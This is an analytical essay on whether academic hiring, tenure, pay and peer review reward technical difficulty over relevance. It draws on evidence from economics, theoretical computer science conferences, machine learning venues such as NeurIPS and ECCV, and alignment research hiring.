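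In 1985 the journalist Robert Kuttner accused American economics departments of training people who were brilliant at obscure mathematics but knew nothing about economic life. David Colander and Arjo Klamer investigated by surveying graduate students at six leading American universities, and published an analysis of 212 responses in 1987. Asked what would put a student on the fast track, 57% of the students rated excellence in mathematics as very important. Only 3% said the same of thorough knowledge of the economy, and 68% called it unimportant.

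Colander later repeated the survey. *The use of mathematics in economics* (Espinosa, Rondon and Romero, 2012) reports that by 2005 the share who rated mathematics very important had fallen to 30%, a drop of almost half in about twenty years, while the share who rated knowledge of the economy very important had risen to 9%. The paper describes the second item as knowledge of economic theory, but Colander and Klamer had asked about the economy itself.

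These are the beliefs of students, who don't sit on hiring committees. They might have rated mathematics highly because they needed it to pass their first-year courses, or because they thought they could learn about the economy later. But the beliefs matter even if they are wrong, since students who expect employers to reward mathematics will spend more time on it.

Students at six elite universities may also be unusual. Colander, Tiziana Dominguez, Gail Hoyt and KimMarie McGoldrick later surveyed students in mid-ranked American programs. According to the blog Economic Logic (2009), these students had more often chosen their program for its location than for its prestige, and seemed interested in a wider range of fields.

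### Tenure and the five leading journals

Young economists at American universities usually have several years to earn tenure, a permanent post, and must leave if they fail. Heckman and Moktan (2020), in *Publishing and Promotion in Economics*, followed the careers of tenure-track economists hired by the top 35 American departments. They found that articles in five journals had a powerful influence on who got tenure and how quickly. The five are the *American Economic Review*, *Econometrica*, the *Journal of Political Economy*, the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* and the *Review of Economic Studies*. Young economists who answered a survey had the same impression.

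Heckman and Moktan thought that basing tenure on publication in five journals was a poor way to find talent, because many influential articles appear elsewhere. They argued that it encourages careerism at the expense of creativity. Their criticism is about where economists publish, and would apply whatever kind of work the five journals printed. Whether the tenure system rewards formalism also depends on what those journals accept. This has changed so much that the same tenure rule would have favoured theorists in 1983 and empirical economists in 2011.

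### Equations and prizes

Espinosa and colleagues tried to connect mathematics to success more directly. They counted the equations in articles by 438 economists, collected from the online archive JSTOR. Of these economists, 64 had won the Nobel Prize in economics and 205 had won at least one of six other honours, such as the presidency of the American Economic Association. The other 169 were randomly chosen from associate and full professors at the top twenty departments who had won none of these.

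| Group | Papers per person | Equations per paper | Statistical tables per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobel laureates | 25.9 | 50.1 | 0.5 |
| Winners of other honours | 22.6 | 39.0 | 0.9 |
| Faculty without these honours | 12.2 | 78.9 | 2.7 |

The least decorated group used the most equations, but it was also the youngest, and economics had become much more mathematical over time. The average article in the sample had 4 equations in the decade from 1895 and 70 in the decade from 1996. A laureate who published mainly in the 1950s would have a low count just because of when they worked.

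Espinosa and colleagues therefore used statistical models that adjusted for age and several other differences. Among economists who had won some honour, those who used more equations were more likely to have a Nobel Prize. When the researchers compared laureates with faculty who had won no honour, the relationship was weak and, if anything, negative. In both comparisons, economists whose papers had many statistical tables were less likely to have the prize.

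Espinosa and colleagues explain their results by arguing that a brilliant idea spreads more easily in a language that other economists share, while mathematics does little for someone without such an idea. The results are also consistent with a prize committee that likes mathematics and chooses from a shortlist of people who are already famous. The study had no measure of ability, and they warned that their results were only correlations. They also counted any expression with something on both sides, so "*p* = 1" counts as much as the key line of a long proof. The study therefore measures how much notation people use, which is only loosely related to difficulty. It is also limited as evidence about hiring and promotion, because almost nobody's job depends on winning a Nobel Prize.

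### Economics turns to data

If employers reward publication in leading journals, a change in what those journals publish should change which skills help economists get hired and promoted. *Six Decades of Top Economics Publishing* (Hamermesh 2012) classified 748 full-length articles from three of the five journals (all but *Econometrica* and the *Review of Economic Studies*), taking one year from each decade. The table gives the percentage of articles that used each method.

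| Year | Pure theory | Theory with simulation | Existing data | Authors' own data | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 50.7 | 1.5 | 39.1 | 8.7 | 0 |
| 1973 | 54.6 | 4.2 | 37.0 | 4.2 | 0 |
| 1983 | 57.6 | 4.0 | 35.2 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 1993 | 32.4 | 7.3 | 47.8 | 8.8 | 3.7 |
| 2003 | 28.9 | 11.1 | 38.5 | 17.8 | 3.7 |
| 2011 | 19.1 | 8.8 | 29.9 | 34.0 | 8.2 |

Pure theory fell from well over half of the articles to less than a fifth in 28 years. In *The Demographic and Research Styles of Economics Writing*, Hamermesh (2025) added 248 articles from 2024 and found that the decline had stopped. By then, articles using experiments or data that authors had gathered themselves made up more than half of the total, up from under 4% four decades earlier. In *Network analysis of “top-five” economics journals*, which covers all five journals from 2000 to 2024, Galofré-Vilà (2026) also found that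 theory had declined, while development, labour and public economics had grown.

Theory became less important inside empirical articles too. By the 1970s, most economists agreed that empirical work should begin with a model of people or firms pursuing their goals, preferably in mathematical form, and then test or measure what the model described. For *Theory and Measurement*, Biddle and Hamermesh (2016) each read 512 empirical articles about microeconomics (the study of individual people, firms and markets) from the five journals and separately judged whether each article made real use of a theory. In the early 1950s, 37% or 43% did, depending on the reader. This rose to 77% or 85% in the mid-1970s and fell to 58% or 67% in 2007–08. For 2015, their figures were 62% and 64%. The 2007–08 articles that used no theory were at least as influential, judging by citations, as those that did.

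A leading field can turn away from formalism within one working lifetime. It's much less clear that anyone caused this by changing the incentives. Hamermesh suggests that the internet made new data easier to assemble, cheap computers made simulation easier, and laboratory experiments matured into a field of their own. Another suggestion is that theory became so obscure that editors of general journals doubted their readers could follow it, in which case difficulty eventually counted against theorists.

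There is a little evidence on whether individual researchers moved between theory and empirical work. A theorist once told Hamermesh that people take up empirical work when they can no longer do theory. Hamermesh checked this using 82 authors who had published in these three journals in more than one of the sampled decades. Of the 55 who had published any theory, 60% published nothing else there. About 17 authors moved from theory to empirical work and about 5 moved the other way, but up to 1993 the few who switched were equally likely to go in either direction. The later imbalance reflects the journals' overall shift toward empirical work, so the theorist's claim was wrong. These numbers suggest that many theorists kept doing theory while other people wrote the empirical papers. However, the sample leaves out anyone who didn't publish in the three journals again, including theorists who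 switched to empirical work without success.

Theorists don't seem to have become less formal. Biddle and Hamermesh thought the mathematics in purely theoretical articles had probably become more complex, and that theorists were increasingly talking to each other. In a study of 24,273 articles from 1970 to 2016, Galiani, Gálvez and Nachman (2023) found that theory papers covered a narrower range of topics over time. Economics changed by giving more space to people with data, which is different from persuading theorists to value relevance more and difficulty less.

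### Did theorists' pay fall too?

Salaries are more direct evidence of what employers value, and American public universities often have to disclose them. Biddle and Hamermesh studied the pay of 100 full professors at six public universities in 1979–80 and 1985–86, and found that those who worked mainly on microeconomic theory earned roughly 10% more than their colleagues. Only about a dozen of the professors were theorists, though. The estimate that controls for the most other differences is 12%, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to about 26%.

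By 2007–08, Biddle and Hamermesh had records for 525 professors at 41 public universities. Theorists earned about 22% more than other professors overall, about 10% more than those at the same university, and about 6% more than those at the same university with similar experience, citations and administrative roles. The 6% estimate has an interval of −1% to 14%, and it depends on who counts as a theorist. It uses a narrow list drawn up by a theorist colleague, while Biddle and Hamermesh's own broader list gives about 1%.

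More than half of the 22% gap disappears when theorists are compared only with others at the same university, because theorists tend to work at universities that pay everyone more. It isn't obvious which comparison is right, because that depends on why those universities hired them. If the universities hired them because they were theorists, the better-paid job is part of the reward, and leaving it out understates the reward. If the universities hired them because they were exceptionally able, the better-paid job should be left out.

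The 6% figure is the closest this literature comes to showing a reward for formalism itself, because it compares people with similar numbers of citations. But citations are a poor measure of relevance, and theorists may have had better outside offers. Being a theorist also isn't the same as doing difficult mathematics. The professors whom Biddle and Hamermesh classed as theoretical econometricians develop statistical methods, which involves plenty of difficult mathematics, but they aren't counted as theorists in these estimates.

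Biddle and Hamermesh concluded that the premium had shrunk only slightly, if at all, even though theory had lost much of its space in the journals. This may be because a salary can reflect a reputation from decades earlier, and most people who were full professors in 2007 began their careers when theory still dominated. The supply of theorists may also have fallen about as fast as demand for them. The data don't show which explanation is right, and they end before theory reached its lowest share. They also don't cover hiring, since everyone in the sample already had a senior post.

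### Did the bias move from theorems to causes?

Much of the new empirical work in economics is about identification, which means finding a comparison that isolates the effect of one thing on another. For example, Israeli schools have had to split a class once it passes 40 pupils, so a year group of 40 can sit in one class while a year group of 41 gets two classes of about 20. Since the two groups are otherwise much alike, Joshua Angrist and Victor Lavy could compare them to estimate how class size affects test scores. Economists call such accidental comparisons natural experiments.

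The mathematics involved is usually ordinary. According to Biddle and Hamermesh, the movement Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke named the "credibility revolution" relied on standard statistical methods instead of complex new ones. The skill lies in noticing the 40-pupil rule and persuading sceptics that parents and head teachers aren't manipulating which side of it they fall on. If economists used to favour difficult mathematics, identification is a departure from that.

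Akerlof's complaint was about hardness bias, a preference for precision over importance, and he counted routine statistics as hard. That bias could easily have survived the shift toward empirical work. An economist who once chose a question because it led to a neat theorem might now choose one because a natural experiment exists. A rule capping classes at 40 pupils lets economists estimate the effect of class size, but they have nothing so convenient for finding out why some countries industrialize or whether the banking system will collapse next year. A young economist with five years to get tenure therefore has an incentive to study class size instead.

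Development, labour and public economics may have grown because researchers in those fields can often compare places before and after a policy change, or run their own trials. Economists may also have turned to these fields because poverty, wages and taxes matter. We can't tell which explanation is right from counts of articles by field.

Critics have also argued that the new articles leave out too much. Michael Keane objected to the idea that empirical work can do without economic theory, and Angus Deaton lamented that graduate schools had stopped teaching price theory. Edward Leamer worried that later students would treat randomization as a magic word, as an earlier generation had treated another statistical technique. Biddle and Hamermesh think that many of the newer articles establish a cause without explaining the behaviour behind it. Someone who knows that smaller classes raised scores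 in Israel, but not why, will have trouble predicting whether they would do so in Brazil.

Defenders of identification reply that it gave economists better answers. Angrist and Pischke described older work in which researchers declared some variables causes and others effects without much justification. A well-known 1986 test by Robert LaLonde suggests that this could produce badly wrong estimates. He examined a job-training programme that had assigned its places at random, so comparing people who got a place with those who did not gave a trustworthy estimate of its effect. He then tried to reproduce that estimate with the standard statistical methods of the time, using people from national surveys as the comparison group. The results varied widely and were often far from the experimental estimate.

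A good natural experiment, unlike a spurious theorem, is necessary to the paper's argument. The case for a method in an applied machine learning paper may be just as strong without the theorem, but there is little reason to believe the result of Angrist and Lavy's study without the 40-pupil rule. Identification may still distort the choice of questions, though the evidence for this is as thin as Akerlof's was.

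### Machine learning counts papers

In machine learning, employers care about papers at leading conferences. Job advertisements for research scientists at large AI companies have often listed publications at conferences such as NeurIPS or ICML as a desirable qualification, and applicants to doctoral programs widely believe that such a paper helps them. Universities also have a reason to hire people who publish often at certain conferences, because doing so can raise a department's place in CSRankings, a popular ranking of computer science departments based on how many papers their faculty publish at those conferences.

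This evidence is about publication counts and doesn't show a preference for formalism. In CSRankings, a NeurIPS paper with a new generalization bound earns a department as much credit as one with a new image classifier. The best-known official criticism of relying on these counts is also about quantity. In 2015 the Computing Research Association, which represents North American computing departments, urged them to judge job candidates by one or two of their best publications instead of by the total.

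However, employers who count papers end up selecting for reviewers' tastes, and counting can magnify the effect of those tastes. Suppose a doctoral student submits eight papers, and a laboratory interviews only people with at least three acceptances. If each paper independently has a 25% chance of acceptance, the student has a 32% chance of an interview. If reviewers' fondness for theorems raises each paper's chance to 30% for a student who includes them, that student has a 45% chance of an interview, even if the laboratory has no interest in theorems. The same arithmetic applies to any other taste, so if Szepesvári was right that beating a benchmark is the surest way to publish, counting papers mostly rewards benchmark scores.

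No published study appears to show that theory counts for more than other work when candidates have equally good publication records. The opposite seems more likely for jobs at industry labs, since companies that train large models need people who can run and debug experiments. Universities may be different, because a theorist can also publish at conferences like STOC and do good work without expensive computers. Those are reasons for a department to hire some theorists, but they don't imply that it overrates them.

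A researcher could fairly easily repeat Biddle and Hamermesh's salary comparison for machine learning. Many American public universities still disclose salaries, and NeurIPS now asks authors to say whether theory is their main contribution, so the researcher would no longer have to guess who the theorists are. The comparison would be most informative for assistant professors, whose pay reflects recent hiring decisions.

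### What alignment organizations say they want

Alignment researchers often work outside universities, and their employers have been fairly open about what they need. In early 2024, MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, interviewed 31 people in the field, including senior researchers, heads of organizations and funders. The interviewers sorted researchers into "connectors", who develop new research directions by linking theory to experiments; "iterators", who run experiments and learn from them quickly; and "amplifiers", who are good at managing people and projects.

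Very small organizations and safety teams at the largest AI companies mostly wanted iterators. Organizations with ten to thirty staff tended to want amplifiers most, because they were growing faster than they could train managers. Connectors come closest to being valued for choosing problems well, but fewer employers wanted them. Someone with an original research direction may prefer to start an organization rather than join one. None of the three types is defined by proving theorems, and even connectors usually need to know how to design an experiment.

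A few employers do look for mathematical ability. The Alignment Research Center works on formal explanations of how neural networks behave, and has recruited people with backgrounds in mathematics and theoretical computer science. But the job requires that ability, so hiring for it would be evidence of a bias only if the organization preferred candidates with harder theorems to those with more useful ones. Meanwhile, jobs in agent foundations have become harder to find. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for years the best-known employer in the field, ended its agent foundations team in 2024.

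Interviews about talent needs record what employers say they want, which may differ from whom they hire. An organization that wants iterators might identify them by their NeurIPS papers, and so select for whatever NeurIPS reviewers like. The answers also depend heavily on who employs people. Most alignment jobs are on experimental teams, so a survey of employers will show demand for experimenters even if a theoretical breakthrough would be worth more.

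A preference for iterators could also have the same cause as hardness bias in economics. After six months, a manager can see whether someone's experiments worked, but may have no idea whether a new research direction was any good. If employers favour iterators for that reason, alignment is biased towards work that is easy to judge, which hurts theorists among others. But employers may just as easily favour iterators because experiments are what the field most needs. The interviews don't distinguish between these explanations, and they took place before AI systems could do much of the coding and running of experiments. As AI systems do more of that work, employers have more reason to pay for good judgement about which experiments are worth running, the ability they find hardest to check at an interview.

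## Can a venue learn to reward ideas and usefulness over difficulty?

Theoretical computer scientists have argued since at least 2008 about how to make their two leading conferences, STOC and FOCS, give more credit for ideas. In March of that year, Aaronson, Borodin and colleagues (2008) argued in *On evaluating conceptual contributions* that program committees were increasingly giving technical considerations dominant weight and conceptual ones very little. They also objected that committees increasingly treated technical simplicity as a drawback, although a simple observation can change how people think about a subject. The ten signatories included Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Richard Karp, whose work the conferences had accepted.

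The signatories used "conceptual" to describe the part of a paper that its author could explain briefly, with very little notation, and that would still change how readers understood the subject. Researchers would discuss this part in a hallway. It may be the main result, such as a new problem that interests the wider field, or it may come up along the way, as when an author models a familiar object differently or connects two things that nobody had connected before. The signatories thought most papers mix conceptual and technical contributions.

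They also explained why reviewers might overlook good ideas. Once experts understand a new idea, it becomes part of how they think, and they forget that it was ever new. The signatories suggested that anyone who dismisses an idea as obvious should have to answer the question "was it obvious to you before reading this article?" A committee could easily adopt this, along with Lipton and Steinhardt's suggestion that reviewers ask whether they would have accepted a paper if its authors had done a worse job.

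The STOC 2008 committee agreed in advance to be more open to conceptual papers that lacked technical depth, according to *STOC Business Meeting, Part I* (Lee, 2008). Its members added a sentence to the call for papers encouraging work that would "broaden the reach of theory" or raise important problems that theorists could help with. The FOCS organizers kept the sentence that year, and FOCS's *Call for Papers* (2010) had similar wording.

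The committee accepted 80 of 325 submissions. Lee noted that it accepted 5 of the 13 papers on congestion and game theory but none of the 13 on metric embeddings, a more purely mathematical subject. Game theory connects computing with economics, so the split fits the new policy. If papers on both subjects had been equally likely to be accepted, a split this uneven would happen only about 4% of the time. But Lee mentioned these two subjects because they stood out, and with enough subjects to choose from, some pair will usually look striking by chance.

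### What the critics said

Aaronson posted the statement on his blog, where most commenters supported it. One of them, Maleq Khan, said he had repeatedly submitted a paper with a simple method and got reviews like "this is very simple", although FOCS had earlier accepted a complicated method with much worse results. This is one author's account of his own rejections, and the sceptics' arguments were more informative.

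An anonymous commenter doubted that peer review could identify conceptual contributions. Reviewers who read a difficult proof generally agree that it contains something non-trivial, but they would probably disagree about which ideas matter, and could all be wrong even when they agreed. In the discussion of Lee's post, another commenter thought that committees already judged conceptual papers largely by their authors' names, because they had little else to judge them by. STOC and FOCS did not hide authors' names from reviewers at the time, so giving extra credit for ideas might have favoured famous authors.

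A commenter using the name Kirk argued that a committee of theorists can't judge how an idea will affect other fields. One of his examples was a paper showing that finding an equilibrium can be as hard for a repeated game as for a game played once, although economists had thought the repeated game was easier. Theorists can check the proof, but they may not know whether economists will be surprised by the result or care about it. Kirk feared that conferences would become like grant competitions, in which whoever makes the biggest unsupported claims looks most important.

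Kirk also asked the signatories to name the papers the new policy had let in. Three of the four papers he had offered as examples of conceptual work, including the one on repeated games, appeared at STOC in 2008. But we can't tell whether an earlier committee would have rejected them.

The mathematician Gil Kalai disagreed with the whole statement. In the debate on Aaronson's blog post *Statement on conceptual contributions in theory*, Kalai wrote that everyone already knows important ideas are important and short proofs can be ingenious. Reviewers still have to decide whether a particular idea is important or a particular short proof ingenious, and general rules of thumb don't help much. He thought committees were right to set a high bar for papers claiming a conceptual breakthrough, and saw no evidence of a real problem. He also found the petition odd because its signatories already had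 plenty of influence on committees.

A rule like "value ideas more" can help reviewers decide what to do with a paper whose idea they already like, though Kalai is right that it can't help them decide which ideas are good. Before 2008, a reviewer might have written that a paper had good ideas but simple proofs. Lee reported that the committee wanted reviewers to like both the ideas and the simplicity of the proofs.

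Several sceptics doubted the complaint about ideas but accepted the one about simplicity. The mathematician Henry Cohn didn't believe that experts often mistake important ideas for obvious ones. Cryptography relies on some very simple ideas from the 1980s, such as calling a cipher secure if an eavesdropper can't tell which of two messages it hides. Experts know these ideas aren't obvious because they have to teach them to every new student. But Cohn agreed that too many people treat overcoming technical difficulties as a badge of honour, and he would have cut the statement down to one point, that technical simplicity is a virtue.

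Paul Beame agreed with Cohn about simplicity. In his experience, committees readily accepted papers that introduced new problems but undervalued new approaches to old ones. If a new approach only re-proved a known result, the authors and the committee would hunt for some tiny improvement to justify accepting the paper. His account is more specific than the statement, and it suggests that authors were already adding results to please reviewers.

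Reviewers could follow Cohn's advice more easily than the rest of the statement, because they can stop marking papers down for short proofs without having to predict what will matter in ten years.

### A defence of technical depth

Lee himself defended using difficulty to measure ideas. Theorists usually study simplified versions of the problems they care about. In the travelling salesman problem, for instance, the aim is to find the shortest route that visits every city, but someone might instead want to minimize customers' average waiting time. If small changes to the old algorithms solved the new version, Lee wasn't sure anyone had learned something new, even if waiting times matter in practice. He therefore judged a new model partly by whether it required new techniques.

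He made up a paper to show what a committee would face if it ignored technical depth. A company has to move a satellite through a series of positions to photograph the Earth, and some positions require longer stops than others. The paper presents a fast algorithm that always comes within 50% of the shortest possible total time. This sounds useful, but a standard algorithm from the 1970s can already do it. The satellite stops at every position exactly once, so the stops add the same total time on any route and can be ignored.

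Mitzenmacher, a computer scientist who supported the statement, replied that no one wanted to publish papers like that. Several of his own papers had simple mathematics and an insight that nobody seemed to have noticed before, but he didn't send them to STOC or FOCS because he expected them to be rejected. Both men could be right, because their examples differ in whether the insight was hard to find. Lee's satellite paper has no insight that a good undergraduate would miss. One commenter on Lee's post suggested separating the two cases by asking whether a paper would still be non-trivial without its proofs.

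Mitzenmacher also wanted credit for evidence that theoretical work is useful in practice, such as a simulation, a prototype or publicly available code. The ten signatories hadn't asked for this. Such evidence is easier to check than a promise in an introduction, and a simulation would have exposed the satellite paper by showing that the stops never affect the best route.

### Too few places

A commenter named Piotr thought the statement was accurate but described only a symptom. STOC and FOCS were receiving far more submissions than a decade earlier without accepting more papers. A committee with few places to give avoids risk, and a solution to a known open problem is a safer choice than a new model.

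This can happen even if the committee doesn't favor difficulty and only wants the best papers. Suppose a conference receives equal numbers of technical and conceptual papers, and quality follows the same bell curve in both groups. Suppose also, using the numbers from the noisy-judgement example, that reviewers' impressions account for 75% of the variation in quality among technical papers but only 25% among conceptual ones. The committee estimates each paper's quality as well as it can, then accepts the papers with the highest estimates.

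The committee has to treat its impressions of conceptual papers cautiously, so it gives few of them very high estimates. If it accepts a quarter of all submissions, 38% of the accepted papers will be conceptual. If submissions double and the number of places stays the same, only 25% will be. STOC's submissions have roughly doubled for 2027, so this pressure on conceptual papers could soon get worse.

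Aaronson agreed with Piotr and suggested accepting 100 or 120 papers instead of about 80. He also proposed that a divided committee could give a risky paper a shorter talk instead of rejecting it. In the illustration, accepting twice as many papers when submissions double would keep the conceptual share at 38%. Authors couldn't easily exploit this reform, because it doesn't create a new criterion for them to imitate. Its main drawback is that acceptance becomes a weaker signal to employers, which gives successful authors a reason to oppose it.

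### Goldreich reads the introductions

Goldreich, one of the ten signatories, later looked for evidence that the field's values had changed. He read the introductions of papers from four STOC conferences for *On the status of intellectual values in TOC* (Goldreich, 2011) and judged what motivation a reader at the time would have seen in each paper. He distinguished intellectual motivation, the wish to understand something, from instrumental motivation, the wish to achieve something, such as a faster algorithm. He also recorded whether the authors stated an intellectual motivation explicitly, for example by writing that they studied one problem to shed light on a more general phenomenon.

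| Motivation | 1983 | 1991 | 1998 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectual, stated explicitly | 42.6% | 37.9% | 50% | 20.8% |
| Intellectual, only implied | 16.7% | 37.9% | 35% | 37.6% |
| Mixed | 31.5% | 17.2% | 10% | 35% |
| Instrumental | 9.2% | 6.9% | 5% | 6.5% |
| Papers read | 54 | 58 | 20 | 77 |

The share of papers with an explicit intellectual motivation fell by half between 1983 and 2007. If we treat each year's papers as a random sample from their period, the drop of 22 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 38 points, so it is probably not just chance. The 1998 figure is much less certain. Goldreich says he got tired and read only 20 of that year's 75 papers, so the true share could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

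But the total share of intellectual papers, explicit and implied, barely changed, from 59.3% in 1983 to 58.4% in 2007. Authors seem to have cared about understanding as much as before but written about it less. An older field has more follow-up papers, which needn't repeat why a topic matters, but this can't fully explain the drop in explicit papers. When Goldreich looked only at papers that explored something new, the explicit share fell even further, from 55% to 22%.

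Goldreich did all the classifying himself, knew each paper's year, and expected to find a decline. He wrote that he had resolved doubtful cases against his hypothesis. Hiding the dates wouldn't have helped much, since he could have guessed the age of almost every paper from its contents.

Goldreich's instrumental category poses a bigger problem for our question because it combines practical usefulness with the display of technical skill. His figures would have moved in the same direction whether theorists had started writing more useful papers or had started showing off. He noticed a few papers that gave a problem's difficulty as the main reason to study it. He found none among the papers he read from the 1980s and 1990s, so they must all have come from 2007. They are the study's most direct sign that difficulty had become a respectable motive, but Goldreich calls them rare.

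He also counted papers that addressed an open problem, which may be more revealing. They made up 7% of the 1983 conference and 32% of the 2007 one. The increase fits Piotr's view that committees increasingly preferred safe choices, but a maturing field also has more open problems to solve. In the 1998 sample, 40% of the papers addressed open problems and half stated an intellectual motivation, so the two can coexist. Goldreich himself thought that solving a problem left by earlier explorers could satisfy curiosity just as well as exploring.

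### Competition and outsiders

Goldreich attributed the decline partly to society, which he thought had been turning away from intellectual values for over a century, and partly to competition within the field. The second explanation comes from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. An academic field begins with people who share an interest in some new questions and give prestige to whoever helps answer them. If the field becomes successful, outsiders such as deans start to reward its most prestigious members, and more people compete for that prestige. But the outsiders don't understand the questions, so they need measures they can compare, such as numbers of publications. Eventually some insiders adopt the same measures and lose interest in the original questions.

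Competition explains the counting of papers better than it explains a preference for difficult proofs. A dean can count someone's STOC papers or read that they solved a famous problem, but can't tell how hard the proof was. Perhaps committees whose decisions affect people's careers want to look objective, so they rely on difficulty because it is the quality reviewers can most easily agree about. Goldreich also admits that he can't explain why the change came in the 2000s and not ten years earlier.

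### A new conference for ideas

Goldreich complained in *What's wrong with STOC/FOCS?* (2009) that the STOC and FOCS committees still preferred papers of average difficulty to easier papers with a much more important message. He and others had founded a conference to do the opposite, Innovations in Computer Science (ICS), which first met in Beijing in January 2010. Six of the ten signatories of the 2008 statement were on its 14-person steering committee.

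ICS promised to give "significant weight to the conceptual message" of each submission and to prefer papers that opened new directions. It planned to accept only about 30 papers, so that participants would have plenty of time to talk. A small conference with a stated purpose can choose reviewers who believe in that purpose, which is harder at a conference that tries to serve the entire field. Goldreich still wanted to keep technical standards. He wrote in *Innovations in Computer Science (ICS)* that a message without any technical details isn't science, and that neither the conceptual nor the technical aspect should dominate a typical evaluation.

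Mitzenmacher was sceptical of the new conference from the beginning because he thought theorists should fix STOC and FOCS, for example by expanding them. In *ICS Papers Announced* (2009), he wrote that he was a bit shocked to see several papers on the first list that looked like mainstream work on coding and information theory. In *ITCS Review* (2011), he still couldn't see from the titles that the papers were more innovative than those at STOC and FOCS. But nobody seemed willing to expand the older conferences, so he asked why 40 very good papers shouldn't have another place to go. He attended the 2020 meeting and reported just over 100 registrations in *ITCS 2020, Reflections* (2020).

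The conference changed its name to Innovations in Theoretical Computer Science (ITCS) in 2012. ITCS still says that it promotes research with a strong conceptual message, but it counts a new technique, or a new use of a known one, as an example of such a message. The founders had included new techniques from the start, and some techniques are new ways of thinking. However, the definition is so broad that almost any good technical paper could arguably meet it. No published study appears to compare ITCS papers with STOC and FOCS papers, so Mitzenmacher's impressions from titles and abstracts are among the few pieces of evidence about whether the conference has kept to its aim.

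ITCS has lasted, and it gives researchers a place to send conceptual papers. But it couldn't by itself change what STOC and FOCS reward, and it may have made change there less urgent by giving dissatisfied researchers an alternative. Employers who count STOC and FOCS papers still favor researchers whose work suits those committees' tastes. In a recent survey, the FOCS organizers asked whether to give conceptual contributions more weight. The ten signatories raised much the same question 18 years earlier, though AI has since become a new reason to ask it.

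### Contribution types at NeurIPS

Machine learning conferences have tried judging different kinds of paper at the same conference by different criteria. Alongside General, Theory and Use-Inspired papers, NeurIPS (2026) introduced two other types for its 2026 conference. Concept & Feasibility is for highly original ideas that are too broad to validate in a single paper, and Negative Results is for papers that mainly contribute an understanding of a negative finding.

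The types address bad decisions caused by reviewers judging papers by unsuitable standards. A reviewer who mostly trains image classifiers might reject a good theorem for lacking experiments, or a good medical application for lacking a new method. Under the guidelines for each type, reviewers should not do this. But a difficult, unimportant theory paper competes mainly with other theory papers, so the types do little about theorists' taste for difficulty.

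NeurIPS asks more of a theory paper than correct proofs. Authors should explain their strategy or the intuition behind a new definition before going into technical details, and make clear which parts of the work are new. They can earn credit for a new framework, which is close to what the ten signatories wanted in 2008. But they don't have to show that anyone outside the theory community could use the result.

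The weak point is that reviewers weigh a theory paper's assumptions against its novelty and the field's norms. They can therefore accept an unrealistic assumption if the result is novel enough, and they require no justification for an assumption that everyone in the field makes.

The researcher who proved which rule for allocating hospital beds is best when every patient stays one night could take advantage of this, because choosing the paper's type in effect chooses which question reviewers will ask. If they submitted it as Use-Inspired, reviewers would ask whether the problem came from the needs of real hospitals, and the paper would probably fail. If they submitted it as Theory, reviewers would compare its assumptions with those of earlier papers about one-night stays. NeurIPS doesn't let anyone change a paper's type after submission.

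Researchers with conceptual papers have a similar choice, which may push them towards mathematics. NeurIPS warns that the bar for significance and originality is high for Concept & Feasibility papers, but gives no such warning about Theory. The NeurIPS handbook describes Concept & Feasibility as suitable for a risky idea with preliminary results, but the reviewing guidelines require strong support for claims and send partially supported ideas to workshops. Someone with a promising idea and modest evidence might sensibly add a theorem and submit the paper as Theory.

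One of the organizers' examples, the 2017 paper that introduced capsule networks, shows how hard these papers are to judge. Capsule networks were a new design for neural networks that did well on simple image-recognition tasks. The paper attracted a lot of attention, but capsule networks never became a standard tool. Accepting it was a success if the aim was to give a bold idea a hearing, but not if reviewers were supposed to predict which ideas would change the field.

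The relevance requirement is clearest for the Negative Results type. A negative result about something that few people would need or want isn't significant, however rigorous the proof. The result also has to contradict a widely held belief. Reddi and colleagues' counterexample to Adam would have been a strong candidate, because almost everyone used Adam and believed that it converged on convex problems.

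NeurIPS doesn't appear to have published acceptance rates by paper type. These would be hard to interpret, since authors choose the type, and those with stronger papers may favor certain types. The reviews would be more useful. NeurIPS publishes them for accepted papers, so researchers could count how often reviewers of theory papers ask whether an assumption holds in practice.

### A stricter version at ECCV

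The European Conference on Computer Vision (ECCV) introduced similar contribution types for 2026, but it asks more of theorists. Its *Guidance to Reviewers on Contribution Types* tells reviewers to consider whether a theory connects clearly to vision problems and whether the results are "insightful rather than purely technical". It also tells them not to penalize a theory paper for lacking a new algorithm or large experiments, or an applied paper for having little methodological novelty.

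ECCV also makes it harder for authors to choose a convenient contribution type. ECCV's *Guidance to Authors on Contribution Types* allows a reviewer who thinks the authors picked the wrong type to judge the paper as a different one. The reviewer has to justify this in the review, and the authors can object in their reply. A reviewer could therefore treat a computer vision counterpart of the bed-allocation paper as an application and ask whether it works.

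This makes a reviewer's standards visible, which is better than letting reviewers silently mark a paper down for not being difficult enough. It also gives reviewers more power. Someone who dislikes conceptual papers could reclassify one as Algorithms/General and fault it for lacking comparisons with rival methods. And because reviewers can say which types they would prefer to review, theory papers may go mostly to reviewers who like theory. They are the best qualified to check proofs, but perhaps also the least likely to question the field's usual assumptions. As with NeurIPS, no acceptance figures by type seem to be public.

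### Leaving importance out of the decision

*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* requires only that a paper's claims be well supported and interest some readers, so reviewers don't have to judge its importance. If reviewers reward difficulty because they can't assess importance, difficulty matters much less at a journal that requires neither.

The rule also works against mathiness. Someone who proves a theorem about convex problems and claims that it explains why their neural network trains well has to drop the claim or find better evidence. But authors can get around the criteria by claiming only that the theorem holds for convex problems, which is true, and the decorative theorem can then stay in the paper. A sound but irrelevant theorem also passes as long as a few specialists would enjoy it.

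Acceptance gives employers little information about a paper's importance, so those who want to rank candidates have to look elsewhere. The NeurIPS journal track gives some journal papers extra visibility by having their authors present posters at the conference. But the track is tiny, and authors who need to impress an employer still have good reason to try the main track first.

### Position papers and refutations

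Position papers let researchers argue directly about what their field should study. One example that NeurIPS gives to authors argues that graph learning research will lose relevance because of poor benchmarks. An author who thinks theorists are working on the wrong question can make the case without a theorem, so position papers address the lack of a respectable outlet for arguments about relevance.

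NeurIPS considered 496 position papers for its 2025 pilot and accepted 40, or about 8%, compared with almost 25% in the main track. A young researcher deciding between a position paper and an ordinary one would have noticed the difference. The low rate may mean that most of the submissions were bad, but cautious committees also avoid risky papers when acceptance rates are this low.

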